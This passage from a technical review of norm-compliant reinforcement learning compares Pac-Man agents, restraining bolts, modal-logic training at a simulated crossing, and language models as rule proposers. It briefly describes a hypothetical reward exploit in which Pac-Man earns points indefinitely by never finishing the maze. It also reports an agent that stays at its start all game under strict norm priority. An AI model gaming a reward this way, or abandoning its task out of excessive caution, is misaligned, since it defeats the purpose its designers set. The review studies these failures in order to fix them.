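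The score policy comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's points. Over 100 games it averaged 1,675.86 points. Noothigattu and colleagues do not report how many ghosts it ate, but the maximum score without eating ghosts is 1,370, so it must have eaten at least 1.5 per game on average.

The constraint policy comes from 100 demonstrations in which the player avoids eating ghosts. The experimenters generated these with a trained agent rather than human players. They trained the agent with an extra penalty of 1,000 for each ghost eaten, then replaced 3% of its actions with random ones to imitate human error. They used IRL to infer a reward for each of four events, and trained the policy on those rewards with reinforcement learning. The last column of the table shows the inferred rewards rescaled to the same overall size as the game's own.

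| Event | Reward in the game | Reward for the demonstrator | Reward inferred by IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Clearing the maze | 500 | 500 | 53 |
| Eating a scared ghost | 200 | −800 | −930 |
| Being caught | −500 | −500 | −225 |

The reward learned by IRL captured the norm but gave far too little weight to winning. Noothigattu and colleagues expected something like this because people demonstrating what to avoid may not show how to score well, which is one reason they trained a separate score policy. The norm was also much easier to learn because "ghosts eaten" was one of only four features, so IRL only had to find the right weight, whereas a robot in a care home would have no such list of features.

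The constraint policy averaged 1,268.52 points and ate three ghosts in 100 games.

The switch, which they call an orchestrator, is a contextual bandit. This is a method for choosing repeatedly between a few options, using information about the current situation and learning from how well each choice turns out. Here the options are the two policies, and the only information about the situation is the distance to the nearest scared ghost. After each step, the chosen policy receives this credit:

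λ × (inferred reward + future value under the constraint policy) + (1 − λ) × (game reward + future value under the score policy)

The user sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the orchestrator always uses the score policy, and at 1 it always uses the constraint policy. During training, the orchestrator randomly draws a plausible estimate of each policy's credit and plays the policy with the higher draw, so it keeps trying a policy while that policy's credit is still uncertain.

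Behaviour changed abruptly as λ increased. The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22. A rough calculation that ignores future values gives a similar threshold. Eating a ghost earns a credit of −930λ + 200(1 − λ), which is negative once λ exceeds 0.18. If ghosts were worth 400 points, the calculated threshold would be 0.30, so an agent with λ at 0.25 would start eating ghosts. A user who wants the norm obeyed therefore needs to know how much the agent could gain by breaking it before choosing λ.

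Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), draw on philosophy to explain what is odd about combining reward and norms in a weighted sum. Unlike good and bad, right and wrong do not come in degrees. A weighted sum treats a forbidden act as a bad outcome that enough points can outweigh, which suits some soft norms but not a strict prohibition.

For moderate values of λ above the tipping point, the orchestrator learned to use the constraint policy whenever a ghost was scared and the score policy otherwise. This is sensible because Pac-Man can break the norm only while a ghost is scared. But the score policy then decides when to eat a power pellet, and it learned to do so in a game where eating ghosts earns points. The constraint policy could therefore take over when Pac-Man has scared ghosts on both sides.

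Noothigattu and colleagues plot the combination's scores but do not give the numbers. The constraint policy already scored within 102 points of the maximum for a player that eats no ghosts, so the combination could improve on it by at most 8% without breaking the norm. A switch would be more useful where the demonstrators are bad at the task or their demonstrations do not cover every situation.

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), a longer version of the same work, considers two simpler designs, which either add the two rewards together or mix the two kinds of demonstration before running IRL. It instead switches between finished policies, because an observer can then see which one is in control at each step. This transparency is limited, because it does not explain why the constraint policy chose a particular move, such as turning left.

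### From a game state to a verdict

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, leave the trained agent as it is and add a program that checks its options before each move. The program, called the normative supervisor, uses defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations in which rules can have exceptions. It has three kinds of rule:

- A strict rule always holds.
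- A defeasible rule holds unless a conflicting rule or a defeater overrides it.
- A defeater proves nothing itself but can block the conclusion of a defeasible rule, which makes it suitable for permissions.

The designer can also rank conflicting rules. Some rules state what is obligatory or forbidden, and others state what counts as what, for example that moving onto a scared ghost counts as eating it. The rules and the facts about the current state together form a defeasible theory.

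Suppose Pac-Man is at position (2, 3) and a scared ghost is directly to the north, at (2, 4). The supervisor works as follows:

1. It translates the state into facts: Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position, and that the ghost is scared.
2. It adds the norm as a defeasible rule: Pac-Man ought not to eat ghosts.
3. It adds rules that connect the norm to the five possible moves. If a scared ghost is no more than one cell from where a move would leave Pac-Man, that move counts as eating the ghost.
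4. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out what follows. It proves that going north is forbidden. It also proves that staying still is forbidden, because the ghost could step onto Pac-Man.
5. The supervisor removes these two moves, and the agent's policy picks the best of the other three.

SPINdle labels each conclusion provable or refutable, and records whether the proof used only facts and strict rules or also defeasible ones. The important conclusions for the supervisor are those of the form "it is obligatory not to go north".

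Sometimes every move is forbidden, for instance when Pac-Man is in a corridor between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then scores each move by the number of rules it would apply minus the number it would defeat, and lets the policy choose among the highest-scoring moves. It also saves a report of the situation so people can find out why the violation happened.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on an agent that had learned to eat ghosts. Over 100 games without the supervisor, the agent averaged 1,503.5 points and ate 1.70 ghosts per game. With the supervisor it averaged 1,211.67 points and ate none.

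They also trained an agent that could not tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones and therefore avoided both. Without a supervisor or any norm, it averaged 1,189.4 points and ate only 0.05 ghosts per game. An agent can therefore have an almost perfect record in this test just by avoiding all ghosts, so the number of ghosts eaten does not show whether an agent represents the norm.

In another version, only blue ghosts were off limits, and the supervised agent ate one blue ghost in 100 games. The violation reports identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. Neufeld and colleagues wrote a rule to keep Pac-Man away from those places when ghosts were near, and the agent then ate no blue ghosts in 100 games. This is weak evidence that the rule worked, since an agent that ate one blue ghost every 100 games on average would have a 37% chance of eating none in 100 games.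 But the example does show that people can read the reports and change the norms without retraining the agent.

### Punishing violations during training

The supervisor considers only the next move, so it can't stop the agent from walking into a trap. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Neufeld therefore also uses it during training. Whenever the agent makes a move that the theorem prover can show to be forbidden, it receives a punishment of −1. The agent learns two separate estimates for each move, one of future points and one of future punishments. This is multi-objective reinforcement learning, and Neufeld tests two ways of choosing a move from the two estimates:

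- The weighted method adds the punishment estimate, multiplied by a weight w, to the points estimate and picks the move with the highest total.
- The ranked method keeps only the moves with the least expected punishment, then picks the one with the most expected points.

Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment does not affect which policies have the fewest expected violations. The weighted method, however, multiplies the punishment by a weight w, so someone still has to find a large enough w. A punishment of −10 with a weight of 5 has the same effect as a punishment of −1 with a weight of 50. If full compliance is possible, a suitable weight always exists, and Neufeld cites an earlier method for calculating it.

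The first tests used a maze with 15 cells, one ghost and one power pellet. The two methods learned the same policy. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor during play only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Punishment during training only | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

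Used alone, the supervisor ruined the agent's play because it kept blocking moves that the policy relied on. Neufeld compares this to a car that is told a road is private only when it reaches the entrance, and so has to turn back when it could have taken another route. Training with punishments gave the agent advance knowledge of the norms, and the supervisor stopped most of the remaining violations.

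The agent with both even scored slightly more than the agent with no norm, which was free to play the same way. The agent with no norm had therefore probably not learned the highest-scoring policy, so this small game is a poor test of how many points an agent loses by complying.

The full-sized maze is a better one. The table puts Neufeld's results there next to the earlier ones.

| Source | Agent | Games | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
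|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noothigattu and colleagues | Score policy | 100 | 1,676 | at least 1.5 |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | Constraint policy | 100 | 1,269 | 0.03 |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | Combination, λ above 0.22 | 100 | in a graph only | almost none |
| Neufeld and colleagues | No norm | 100 | 1,504 | 1.70 |
| Neufeld and colleagues | Supervisor during play | 100 | 1,212 | 0 |
| Neufeld | No norm | 1,000 | 1,546 | 1.67 |
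| Neufeld | Supervisor during play | 1,000 | 1,216 | 0.043 |
| Neufeld | Punishment during training | 1,000 | 1,228 | 0.034 |
| Neufeld | Both | 1,000 | 1,204 | 0.021 |

In Neufeld's tests, adding the supervisor lowered the agent's average score by about 330 points. Nearly all of that loss came from the forbidden ghosts it no longer ate, which would have been worth about 325 points. The agent otherwise played as well as before.

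The supervised agent ate 43 ghosts in Neufeld's 1,000 games, so the 2021 result, in which it ate no ghosts in 100 games, was probably due partly to luck or to that agent's particular training. Neufeld concludes that punishment during training works better than the supervisor alone, but the difference between 34 ghosts with punishment and 43 with the supervisor is too small to be sure. There is stronger evidence that using both works better than using the supervisor alone.

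The small differences in score between the two research groups mean little. Losing a game lowers the score by at least 1,000 points, so if agents win about nine games in ten, a gap of 57 points between two averages over 100 games could easily be due to chance.

### An exception to the rule

Neufeld wrote the 2022 norm in a more roundabout way, which makes it easier to see what the logic adds:

1. Pac-Man ought to be benevolent.
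2. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent.
3. Eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and so does eating an orange ghost.

In a further test, Neufeld added an exception that allows Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts. The exception is a defeater, which blocks the proof that moving towards a nearby scared blue ghost is forbidden, so the supervisor leaves that move available. Pac-Man still may not eat orange ghosts, because nothing blocks the proof for them.

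| Agent in the full-sized maze | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor during play | 0.831 | 0 |
| Punishment during training, colours not distinguished | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Punishment during training, colours distinguished | 0.813 | 0.020 |

The supervisor applied the exception correctly to an agent that had never trained with it. The agent trained with punishments kept avoiding both kinds of ghost, because its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. It learned the exception only after Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each colour.

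The reward that Noothigattu and colleagues inferred has the same limitation, because it has one weight for all ghosts. If demonstrators ate only blue ghosts, that weight would be wrong for one colour or the other. With a separate weight for each colour, IRL could learn to reward eating blue ghosts and penalise eating orange ones, and the agent would then behave correctly.

However, these weights would not record that the blue ghosts are an exception to a general rule. If the permission is later withdrawn, someone can delete one line from the logic, and the existing rule about benevolence will again forbid eating blue ghosts. The learned weights contain no such rule, so the agent would need new demonstrations. Similarly, if a pink ghost appears, adding one line to the logic, stating that eating a pink ghost counts as eating a person, is enough to protect it, whereas the weights for blue and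 orange don't cover pink.

Turning the prover's verdicts into punishments loses some of this detail. Suppose a care robot ought to wait outside a resident's room, but if it goes in, it ought to apologise. The duty to apologise is called a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only after a violation. Neufeld shows that the 2022 method would punish going in equally with or without an apology, because the duty to wait forbids both, so the robot would have no reason to learn to apologise.

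### What it costs to write the norm down

Noothigattu and colleagues' agent learns the norm from behaviour, while Neufeld and colleagues' agent is given it in writing. The supervisor's results therefore do not show how well a machine can discover norms. The constraint policy impressively ate about as few ghosts as the supervised agents, but its demonstrator had been trained with a penalty for eating them. Neither group tested its system on the behaviour of people following a norm of their own.

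Learning from behaviour spares the designer from specifying what to do in every situation, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2022) point out, but it assumes that the observed behaviour is ethical. Written rules avoid that assumption, but someone has to know the norm and express it in terms the machine can detect.

Even for a simple rule like "do not eat ghosts", Neufeld and colleagues had to define when a ghost is in range for each of the five moves, decide how cautious Pac-Man should be about where a ghost might go next, and connect each move to the idea of eating. They could do this because they knew exactly how the game works. A rule such as "do not disturb residents" would require similar definitions for noise, light, time of day and much else.

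Running the rules takes little time by comparison. SPINdle's running time grows linearly with the size of the theory. In Pac-Man, theories rarely had more than 50 rules, and the prover took about 1 millisecond on average to reach its conclusions. When no move was allowed, scoring the alternatives took about 46 milliseconds. The supervisor keeps these theories small by generating the rules about positions for each state, which is faster than giving the prover every possible rule at once.

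### Restraining bolts and the trouble with strict priorities

Much of the later research by Neufeld's group replaces the theorem prover with restraining bolts. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) named these after a device in science fiction. A restraining bolt is a set of temporal logic formulas, each with a reward attached. An automaton tracks each formula, as in the care-robot example. The formulas can refer to features of the world that the agent does not use for its own task.

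The original restraining bolt rewards an agent for satisfying a formula. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalises violations instead, because an agent also satisfies a norm whenever the norm does not apply. If Pac-Man gained 2 points for every step without a violation and lost only 1 point per step for the time taken, it could keep raising its score by never finishing the maze.

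With these bolts, people still had to find suitable penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changed. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) addresses both problems by treating each norm as a separate objective. An algorithm can then calculate penalties that enforce a strict order of priority, so that complying with a lower norm never makes up for violating a higher one.

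Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, argue that strict priority is a mistake in risky environments. If almost anything the agent does slightly raises the risk of violating the most important norm, strict priority makes it neglect every other norm and its task. This had already happened in 2022, when Neufeld used the ranked method in the full-sized maze and Pac-Man stayed at its starting point for the whole game because it could never eat a ghost there.

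The 2026 method lets a user define what counts as a good overall result. In the version tested, a large improvement on a less important norm can outweigh a slight worsening on a more important one. A search procedure then tries different penalties until it finds a policy that does well by this measure. The size of the penalty therefore matters again, as λ did in the method of Noothigattu and colleagues, but users can express their priorities as the results they want and let the search set the penalties.

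The method also replaces tables of values with neural networks, which can handle far more states than the 2025 algorithm can. Neufeld and colleagues tested it in a Pac-Man maze with 55 dots and two ghosts, and report that it performed better overall than strict priorities did. They represent a permission as a formula that describes when the agent is exempt from an obligation, so exceptions remain explicit.

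Neufeld and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Adam and Eiter that also corrects a finished policy, changing as few of its decisions as possible to make it comply. The method needs an abstract model of the environment and handles only norms that require something to remain true over a period. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also keeps the agent's task separate from its norms, on the grounds that it is easy to make mistakes when balancing the two in a reward. It uses a different deontic logic to specify what the agent must and may do.

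All of these later systems start from norms people have written. The 2026 agents also need a program that labels each state with relevant facts, such as whether a scared ghost is near. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption outside a game, and suggest that software that recognises objects in images could supply the labels.

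## Combining demonstrations, written rules and evidence

Demonstrations show how people handle the situations they meet, while a written rule can also cover situations nobody has met yet. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (Sulc, 2026) combines the two in a test with simulated cars at a pedestrian crossing. The learner watches drivers who always obey a hidden norm, and an expert gives it one rule that covers part of that norm. The learner must then judge drivers who may break the norm.

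### A rule for situations that nobody demonstrated

Each of the 384 situations combines the car's position, the colour of the light, the presence of an emergency vehicle, the distance to the nearest pedestrian and the type of vehicle. The car can stay where it is or advance by one position. Under the hidden norm, it may always wait at the stop line. It may enter the crosswalk only if the light is green, no emergency vehicle is present and no pedestrian is closer than 3 metres. It may not stop in the crosswalk.

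The learner was trained on about 1,570 moves by 300 drivers. In these recordings, pedestrians crossed only when the drivers' light was red, and no driver hesitated at a green light. Of the 216 situations used in training, about 81 never occurred in the recordings, including every green light with a pedestrian closer than 3 metres. The expert's rule fills part of this gap by forbidding a car to be on the crosswalk at the same time as a pedestrian, but it does not cover pedestrians one or two metres away.

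Sulc uses modal logic to turn written rules into training signals for a neural network that gives each move a degree of permission between 0 and 1. In this logic, a condition is obligatory if it holds after every permitted move, and permitted if it holds after at least one. Suppose a car is at a red light and the network permits driving through to degree 0.6. The rule "do not move on red" then holds only to degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the network is trained to remove the shortfall of 0.6. In Sulc's worked example, training lowers the permission to about 0.03.

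A network could satisfy any prohibition by forbidding everything, so Sulc adds a standard principle of modal logic called axiom D. Here it means that every situation has at least one permitted move. Training at the crossing has four elements:

1. Raise the permission of each move that drivers made, and lower the permission of the move they could have made instead.
2. Lower the permission of any move that breaks the written rule.
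3. Where neither move is permitted, raise the permission of one of them, as axiom D requires.
4. Before applying axiom D, set the permission of every rule-breaking move to 0. This step is the mask.

The mask is necessary because axiom D can counteract a written rule. Suppose the light is green and a pedestrian is on the crosswalk. All the recorded drivers went on green, so the network might start with a permission of 0.9 for entering and 0.1 for waiting. The written rule lowers the permission for entering, but axiom D raises whichever permission is already higher, which is still the one for entering. Without the mask, the forbidden move became permitted again in three of five runs. The mask holds the permission for entering at 0, so only the permission for waiting can rise.

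Sulc tested each method on 2,000 new drivers per run, half of whom broke the norm. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Flagged: entering with a pedestrian on the crosswalk | Flagged: entering with a pedestrian 1–2 m away | Wrongly flagged: permitted waits | Wrongly flagged: compliant drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit only the moves observed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Demonstrations alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
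| Demonstrations, with the rule applied afterwards | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Demonstrations, rule, axiom D and mask | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

The classifier that learned from demonstrations alone never flagged a car that entered on green with a pedestrian in its way. Applying the rule afterwards corrected this but left the car with no permitted move, because the classifier still classified waiting at a green light as wrong. With axiom D, the full model usually inferred that the car may wait, although no driver had demonstrated this.

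The full model still missed 71% of the violations in which a pedestrian was one or two metres away, and its success varied widely between runs. If an expert had written the 3-metre limit into the rule, it would have caught them all. A second written rule, that a car may always wait at the stop line, would have removed the false alarms about waiting, even without axiom D. The axiom is most useful where nobody thought to write down such a permission.

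Axiom D can also be false. Pac-Man has no permitted move when it is trapped between two scared ghosts, but a model trained with the axiom would still have to classify one as permitted. The axiom does not recover every permission either. None of the models learned that a car may wait on green when the nearest pedestrian is further away, because no observed driver waited there and permitting the car to enter already satisfied the axiom.

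### Language models as proposers of rules

A human expert wrote the rule for the crossing, but a language model can also generate rules. This could help methods that depend on a list of candidates, like the 68 rules of Oldenburg and Tan, or that search through trillions of temporal formulas. The language model's output only has to include the right rule, because a separate calculation can compare each candidate with what people do.

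In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) tested such proposals on 58 pairs of people. In each round of the game, both partners chose one of six parking spots without seeing the other's choice. They paid a lot if they chose the same spot and got a discount if they chose different spots of the same colour. The pairs could agree on a procedure in a chat. For example, one partner could take the cheapest spot of a colour and the other the second cheapest, and they could swap roles each round.

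A language model read each pair's messages and choices from the first half of the game and wrote five programs that might describe the agreement. Yu and Thompson compared these programs with the pairs' choices in the second half. The best-fitting programs had an average overlap of 0.66 with those choices, compared with 0.045 for random choice and 0.56 for programs written by trained people for some of the pairs. If Yu and Thompson also used the second half to pick the best of the five programs, 0.66 is slightly too high. The comparison was still a real test, because the language model had not seen the second-half choices when it wrote the programs.

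A learner can also keep several proposals and weigh them. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) have a language model write many short programs that might explain someone's behaviour. Each program predicts one action at every step. The learner gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the other actions, to allow for occasional deviations. It then uses Bayesian inference to update the probability of each program.

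If there are five possible actions and ε is 0.1, a correct prediction has a likelihood of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.025, so each error divides a program's odds by 36. If two programs start out equally probable, then after ten actions one with no errors is 1,296 times as probable as one with two. Jha and colleagues report up to 50% better accuracy than competing methods in predicting what people and simulated agents do next.

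Neither system determines whether an action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. For example, the program "wait for the green light, then go" predicts the same behaviour whether drivers fear a fine, follow a norm or act from habit.

Testimony can also guide which rules a learner proposes. The learner in *Language and Experience* (2025) plays video games without knowing their rules. A game with five objects has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules. If someone tells the learner that "yellow kills you", a language model makes it more likely to propose rules of that kind. The learner then weighs whole sets of rules against both the advice and its own experience. These rules describe what happens in a game and are not norms, but the same design would let a care robot test a colleague's advice against what it sees.

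Language models can write reward functions too. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses one in an evolutionary search that turns expert trajectories into a reward function written as program code. People can read and check this code, which addresses part of Arnold and colleagues' complaint that rewards are hard to discuss. However, the code still does not record whether a low reward stands for a prohibition or a dislike.

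*LCO* (2026) has a language model draft three to five safety constraints, such as a ban on deleting protected files, from a task description alone. This suits dangers that are obvious in advance, but it cannot reveal a local norm. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes learning such constraints from demonstrations instead.

The outside check is important because language models are unreliable judges of their own proposals. In tests by Li and colleagues, the stronger models' stated beliefs improved for about 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm. A simple program that compared each belief with the record would have rejected the false belief that GPT-5.6 Sol held through 173 unpunished moves.

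In one case from *Reading the Room*, the group's norm was to include a certain symbol in every message. Individual members also had their own habits, such as using the word "side". The language model wrote a rule that required both the symbol and the habits. Checking this rule against the transcripts could have refuted it, since the group did not exclude members who lacked one another's habits. When Li and colleagues added an unrelated habit to eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered, the model never mistook the habit for the norm, but its performance fell on two of them.

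No published system appears to combine explicit rules, reward-based learning and a separate record of the evidence for each norm. Several combine two of these. The Pac-Man agents of Noothigattu and colleagues and of Neufeld and colleagues, for example, combine rewards with a norm. *Rules, Belief Functions and Default Logic* (Wilson, 2013) provides a mathematical framework for using rules with exceptions within Dempster-Shafer theory.

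Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, learn temporal logic formulas from recordings that may contain errors, such as a missed signal. For each recording, the formula must fit either the recording itself or at least one version that differs from it in a few places. This deals with uncertainty about what happened, but not about whether a norm explains it.

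Sulc's software almost keeps the missing record, because it can store each truth value as an interval, much like the range from belief to plausibility. In the crossing model, however, the interval's two ends differ only because of a smoothing step in the calculation. A high truth value for permission can mean either that the evidence never contradicted it or that there was no evidence. The model also does not learn from rewards.

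### When a second component is worth adding

Suppose a designer is deciding whether to add a written rule to an agent that has learned a norm from demonstrations. The rule helps when it stops violations that the learned norm would have missed, and does harm when it blocks permitted acts. It is worth adding if

v × m × g × c > (1 − v) × f × b + k

Here v is the share of possible acts that are forbidden, m is the share of forbidden acts that the learned norm misses, and g is the share of those misses that the rule catches. Each violation causes a net loss c. The rule wrongly blocks a share f of permitted acts, each of which would have brought a benefit b. The cost per decision of building and running the extra component is k.

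For illustration, suppose 10% of acts are forbidden, the learned norm misses 20% of the forbidden acts, c = 10 and b = 4. The table leaves out k.

| Written rule | Gain | Loss | Net effect per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of the misses and blocks no permitted acts | 0.14 | 0 | +0.14 |
| Catches only violations that the learned norm already catches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Catches 70% of the misses but blocks 5% of permitted acts | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 |

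The components therefore have to make mistakes on different cases. At the crossing, the rule that Sulc applied afterwards caught all the missed violations with a pedestrian on the crosswalk but none with a pedestrian one or two metres away. The rule was correct, so it caused no new false alarms. A rule is more likely to cover the gaps in the demonstrations if it comes from a different source. If a language model proposes rules only from the same recordings, the rules will probably have the same gaps, but rules it draws from general knowledge about pedestrians may not.

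The inequality assumes that the agent treats the learned norm as certain. If the agent also has a measure of how uncertain the norm is, it can follow the norm where the evidence is good and ask where it is not. The planner, the component that chooses actions, needs access to this measure.

### Using an uncertainty interval to decide

In an example with invented numbers, a care robot could take a shortcut through the lounge. Its interval for "this is forbidden" is [0.3, 0.6], and a violation carries a penalty of 10. The expected penalty therefore lies between 0.3 × 10 = 3 and 0.6 × 10 = 6. Using only the midpoint, 0.45, would give an expected penalty of 4.5.

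| Benefit of the shortcut | Decision with the interval | Decision with the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | take it, since 7 is more than 6 | take it |
| 4 | ask, since 4 is between 3 and 6 | refrain |
| 2 | refrain, since 2 is less than 3 | refrain |

When the benefit is 4, whether the robot should act or refrain depends on where the true probability lies in the interval. Suppose it can also ask whether the shortcut is allowed, get a reliable answer, and take the shortcut only if the answer is yes. Asking reduces the value of the outcome by 1. If the probability that the shortcut is forbidden is 0.3, asking is worth 0.7 × 4 − 1 = 1.8, acting 1 and refraining 0. If the probability is 0.6, asking is worth 0.6, acting −2 and refraining 0. Asking is also best at every probability in between.

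If one answer is not conclusive, the robot can update the interval and decide again. Suppose it uses the 2017 update and gives each answer a weight of 0.2. If the first person says the shortcut is forbidden, the interval becomes [0.44, 0.68]. The expected cost is then at least 4.4, which is more than the benefit of 4, so the robot refrains. If the first person says the shortcut is allowed, the interval becomes [0.24, 0.48]. The expected cost is then between 2.4 and 4.8, a range that includes the benefit, so the robot asks a second person. If that person also says it is allowed, the interval becomes about [0.19, 0.38]. The expected cost is then at most about 3.8, so the robot takes the shortcut. A robot that used the midpoint of the interval would have taken it after the first person's permission.

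An agent with a single probability can also decide to ask, if its planner treats asking as an option. At a probability of 0.45, if asking subtracts 1 from the payoff and the answer is reliable, the expected value of asking is 0.55 × 4 − 1 = 1.2, which is better than refraining. But a single probability doesn't show whether more answers are likely to change it. The width of the interval shows this under the 2017 update, but not in Ayub and Wagner's system, where it reflects contradictory answers.

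Under the interval rule, the robot also compares only acting and refraining before it considers asking a question. If asking had no drawbacks, the robot should ask in all three rows of the table. If nobody is around to answer, it needs another way to decide, and using the upper end of the interval is sensible where a violation would do serious harm.

Some planners cannot use an interval. The planner in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) chooses the decision with the smallest weighted total of norm violations. Each norm has one fixed weight, which can represent how serious a violation is but not how doubtful the norm is. The logic in *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) is closer to what the robot needs. It favours actions that both reduce uncertainty and lead to better results by the agent's norms, so in some situations the agent ought to ask.

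Sulc's experiment with code review shows how much money a system can save by consulting reviewers only when necessary. The system had to accept or reject 328 changes to computer programs, half of which contained a bug. Its reviewers were an automated test and 16 language models. It consulted them from cheapest to most expensive, and stopped once their reports had ruled out either all bugs or a correct change. Consulting every reviewer would have led to the same decisions but cost 190 times as much in fees for the paid models.

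But the system judged only 86.7% of the changes correctly, while accepting every change that passed the automated test would have been correct for 93.6%. The system had rounded each reviewer's record to "possible" or "impossible". If a reviewer raised a particular false alarm on 9% of correct changes, the system treated that alarm as proof of a bug and never revised that conclusion. Sulc recommends keeping the degrees instead of rounding them, or using the method only to choose whom to ask.

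### When an extra component does harm

A wrong rule does the most damage in the situations it was written to cover. Suppose the expert at the crossing had mistakenly written that cars must keep moving on green even if a pedestrian is close. No recorded driver had faced that situation, so nothing in the demonstrations would have contradicted the rule. Sulc acknowledges that the training penalty does not detect wrong axioms. However, a designer can check a rule against the data in the situations that both cover. In the illustration with the inequality, a rule that catches 70% of the misses does more harm than good once it wrongly blocks about 4% of permitted acts.

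Making a doubtful rule soft may not help, because a flexible model can hide the contradiction. In another of Sulc's tests, warehouse robots reported which shelves they knew to be full, but one robot's camera always showed a certain shelf as full. Sulc added the axiom that whatever a robot knows is true. As a strict requirement, the axiom left 39 of the faulty robot's reports in open contradiction, which pointed to the fault. As a soft penalty, it produced a model in which the camera seemed to work, and the fit to the robot's reports fell only from 0.96 to 0.91.

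Evidence that arrives by two routes can be counted twice. Suppose a manager says that trolleys are forbidden in the lounge, and the robot gives this a mass of 0.6, so its belief interval is [0.6, 1]. A designer hears the same remark and adds it as a written rule, also with a mass of 0.6. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Suppose also that the penalty for a violation is 10 and the benefit is 7. Before the rule is added, the expected penalty is between 6 and 10, so the robot should ask. Afterwards it is at least 8.4, so the robot refrains, although it has no new evidence.

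Dempster's rule assumes that pieces of evidence are independent. Its measure of conflict, which *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* sets out, depends on how much mass the rule discards. For two copies of one remark the rule discards none, so the measure does not reveal the double counting. Wilson's result that belief can serve as a lower limit on probability also depends on independence assumptions. The robot should therefore record where each piece of evidence came from and merge copies before combining the evidence. The same applies to rules that a language model proposes, because a rule will look better than it is if it is tested on the behaviour that suggested it. This is why Yu and Thompson's use of later choices matters.

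On some tasks, a second component adds work without improving the result. Sulc reports that simpler established methods do as well on most of the tasks in the paper, and that near the recorded situations at the crossing, a list of the observed moves catches violations as well as any model does. If a designer can write down the whole norm, demonstrations add nothing to it and make it slower to change. Raising the safe distance from 3 to 5 metres would take one edit to a written rule. A system that had also learned from drivers who kept to the old limit would need new recordings too. Without them, it would still approve cars that pass 4 metres from a pedestrian wherever the written rule did not override it.

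## Comparing the methods across learning situations

No published study appears to have given the same observations to a learner that uses belief intervals and one that uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), so a designer choosing between them has little direct evidence. Scheutz and Little write in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* that nobody has directly compared learners that store explicit norms with learners that only adjust their behaviour to rewards. Kasenberg and colleagues tried one of each kind in 2018, but on different tasks. Any claim about which method suits which situation is therefore a prediction based on how the methods work, and it still needs to be tested.

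### The closest existing comparison

Scheutz and Little used a simulated supermarket to test a learner that represents norms explicitly, but without belief intervals. Programs called monitors detect violations of 12 norms, including those against shoplifting, blocking the exit and standing too close to other shoppers. The learner watches shoppers who obey the norms. If it has seen only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory there. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden and then practises the task without them.

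In one test, a reinforcement learning agent demonstrated how to fetch a shopping basket. It gained 1,000 points for reaching the baskets and lost 50 for each norm violation. From 1,000 of its trajectories, the norm learner inferred a single obligatory action in 278 of 349 positions. The norm learner then completed the task almost every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 practice rounds to do well. A maximum-entropy IRL learner took about 50 hours to train. It recovered the reward for reaching the baskets and the small penalty for each step, which Scheutz and Little consider useless for learning norms.

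No violation count is reported for the IRL learner, so the two learners can be compared on speed but not on compliance. The explicit learner avoided violations because it only took actions that compliant shoppers had taken, in a world where every action has a predictable result. It also ruled out every harmless action that nobody had demonstrated.

It made a similar mistake with more general obligations. It inferred from two complete shopping trips that shoppers must get a basket, pick up food, pay and go to the exit. Only the duty to pay clearly matches one of the 12 norms. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the learner considers obligatory may just be the best one available. A fair comparison should count these errors as well as violations.

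### Ten walkers and two learners

The ten walkers who kept off the lawn show how differently the two methods can treat the same behaviour. Suppose a belief-interval learner counts each walk as an endorsement of "keep off the lawn" and gives it a weight of 0.2. After ten walks, belief is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89 and plausibility is 1. The calculation does not include the effort of taking the path.

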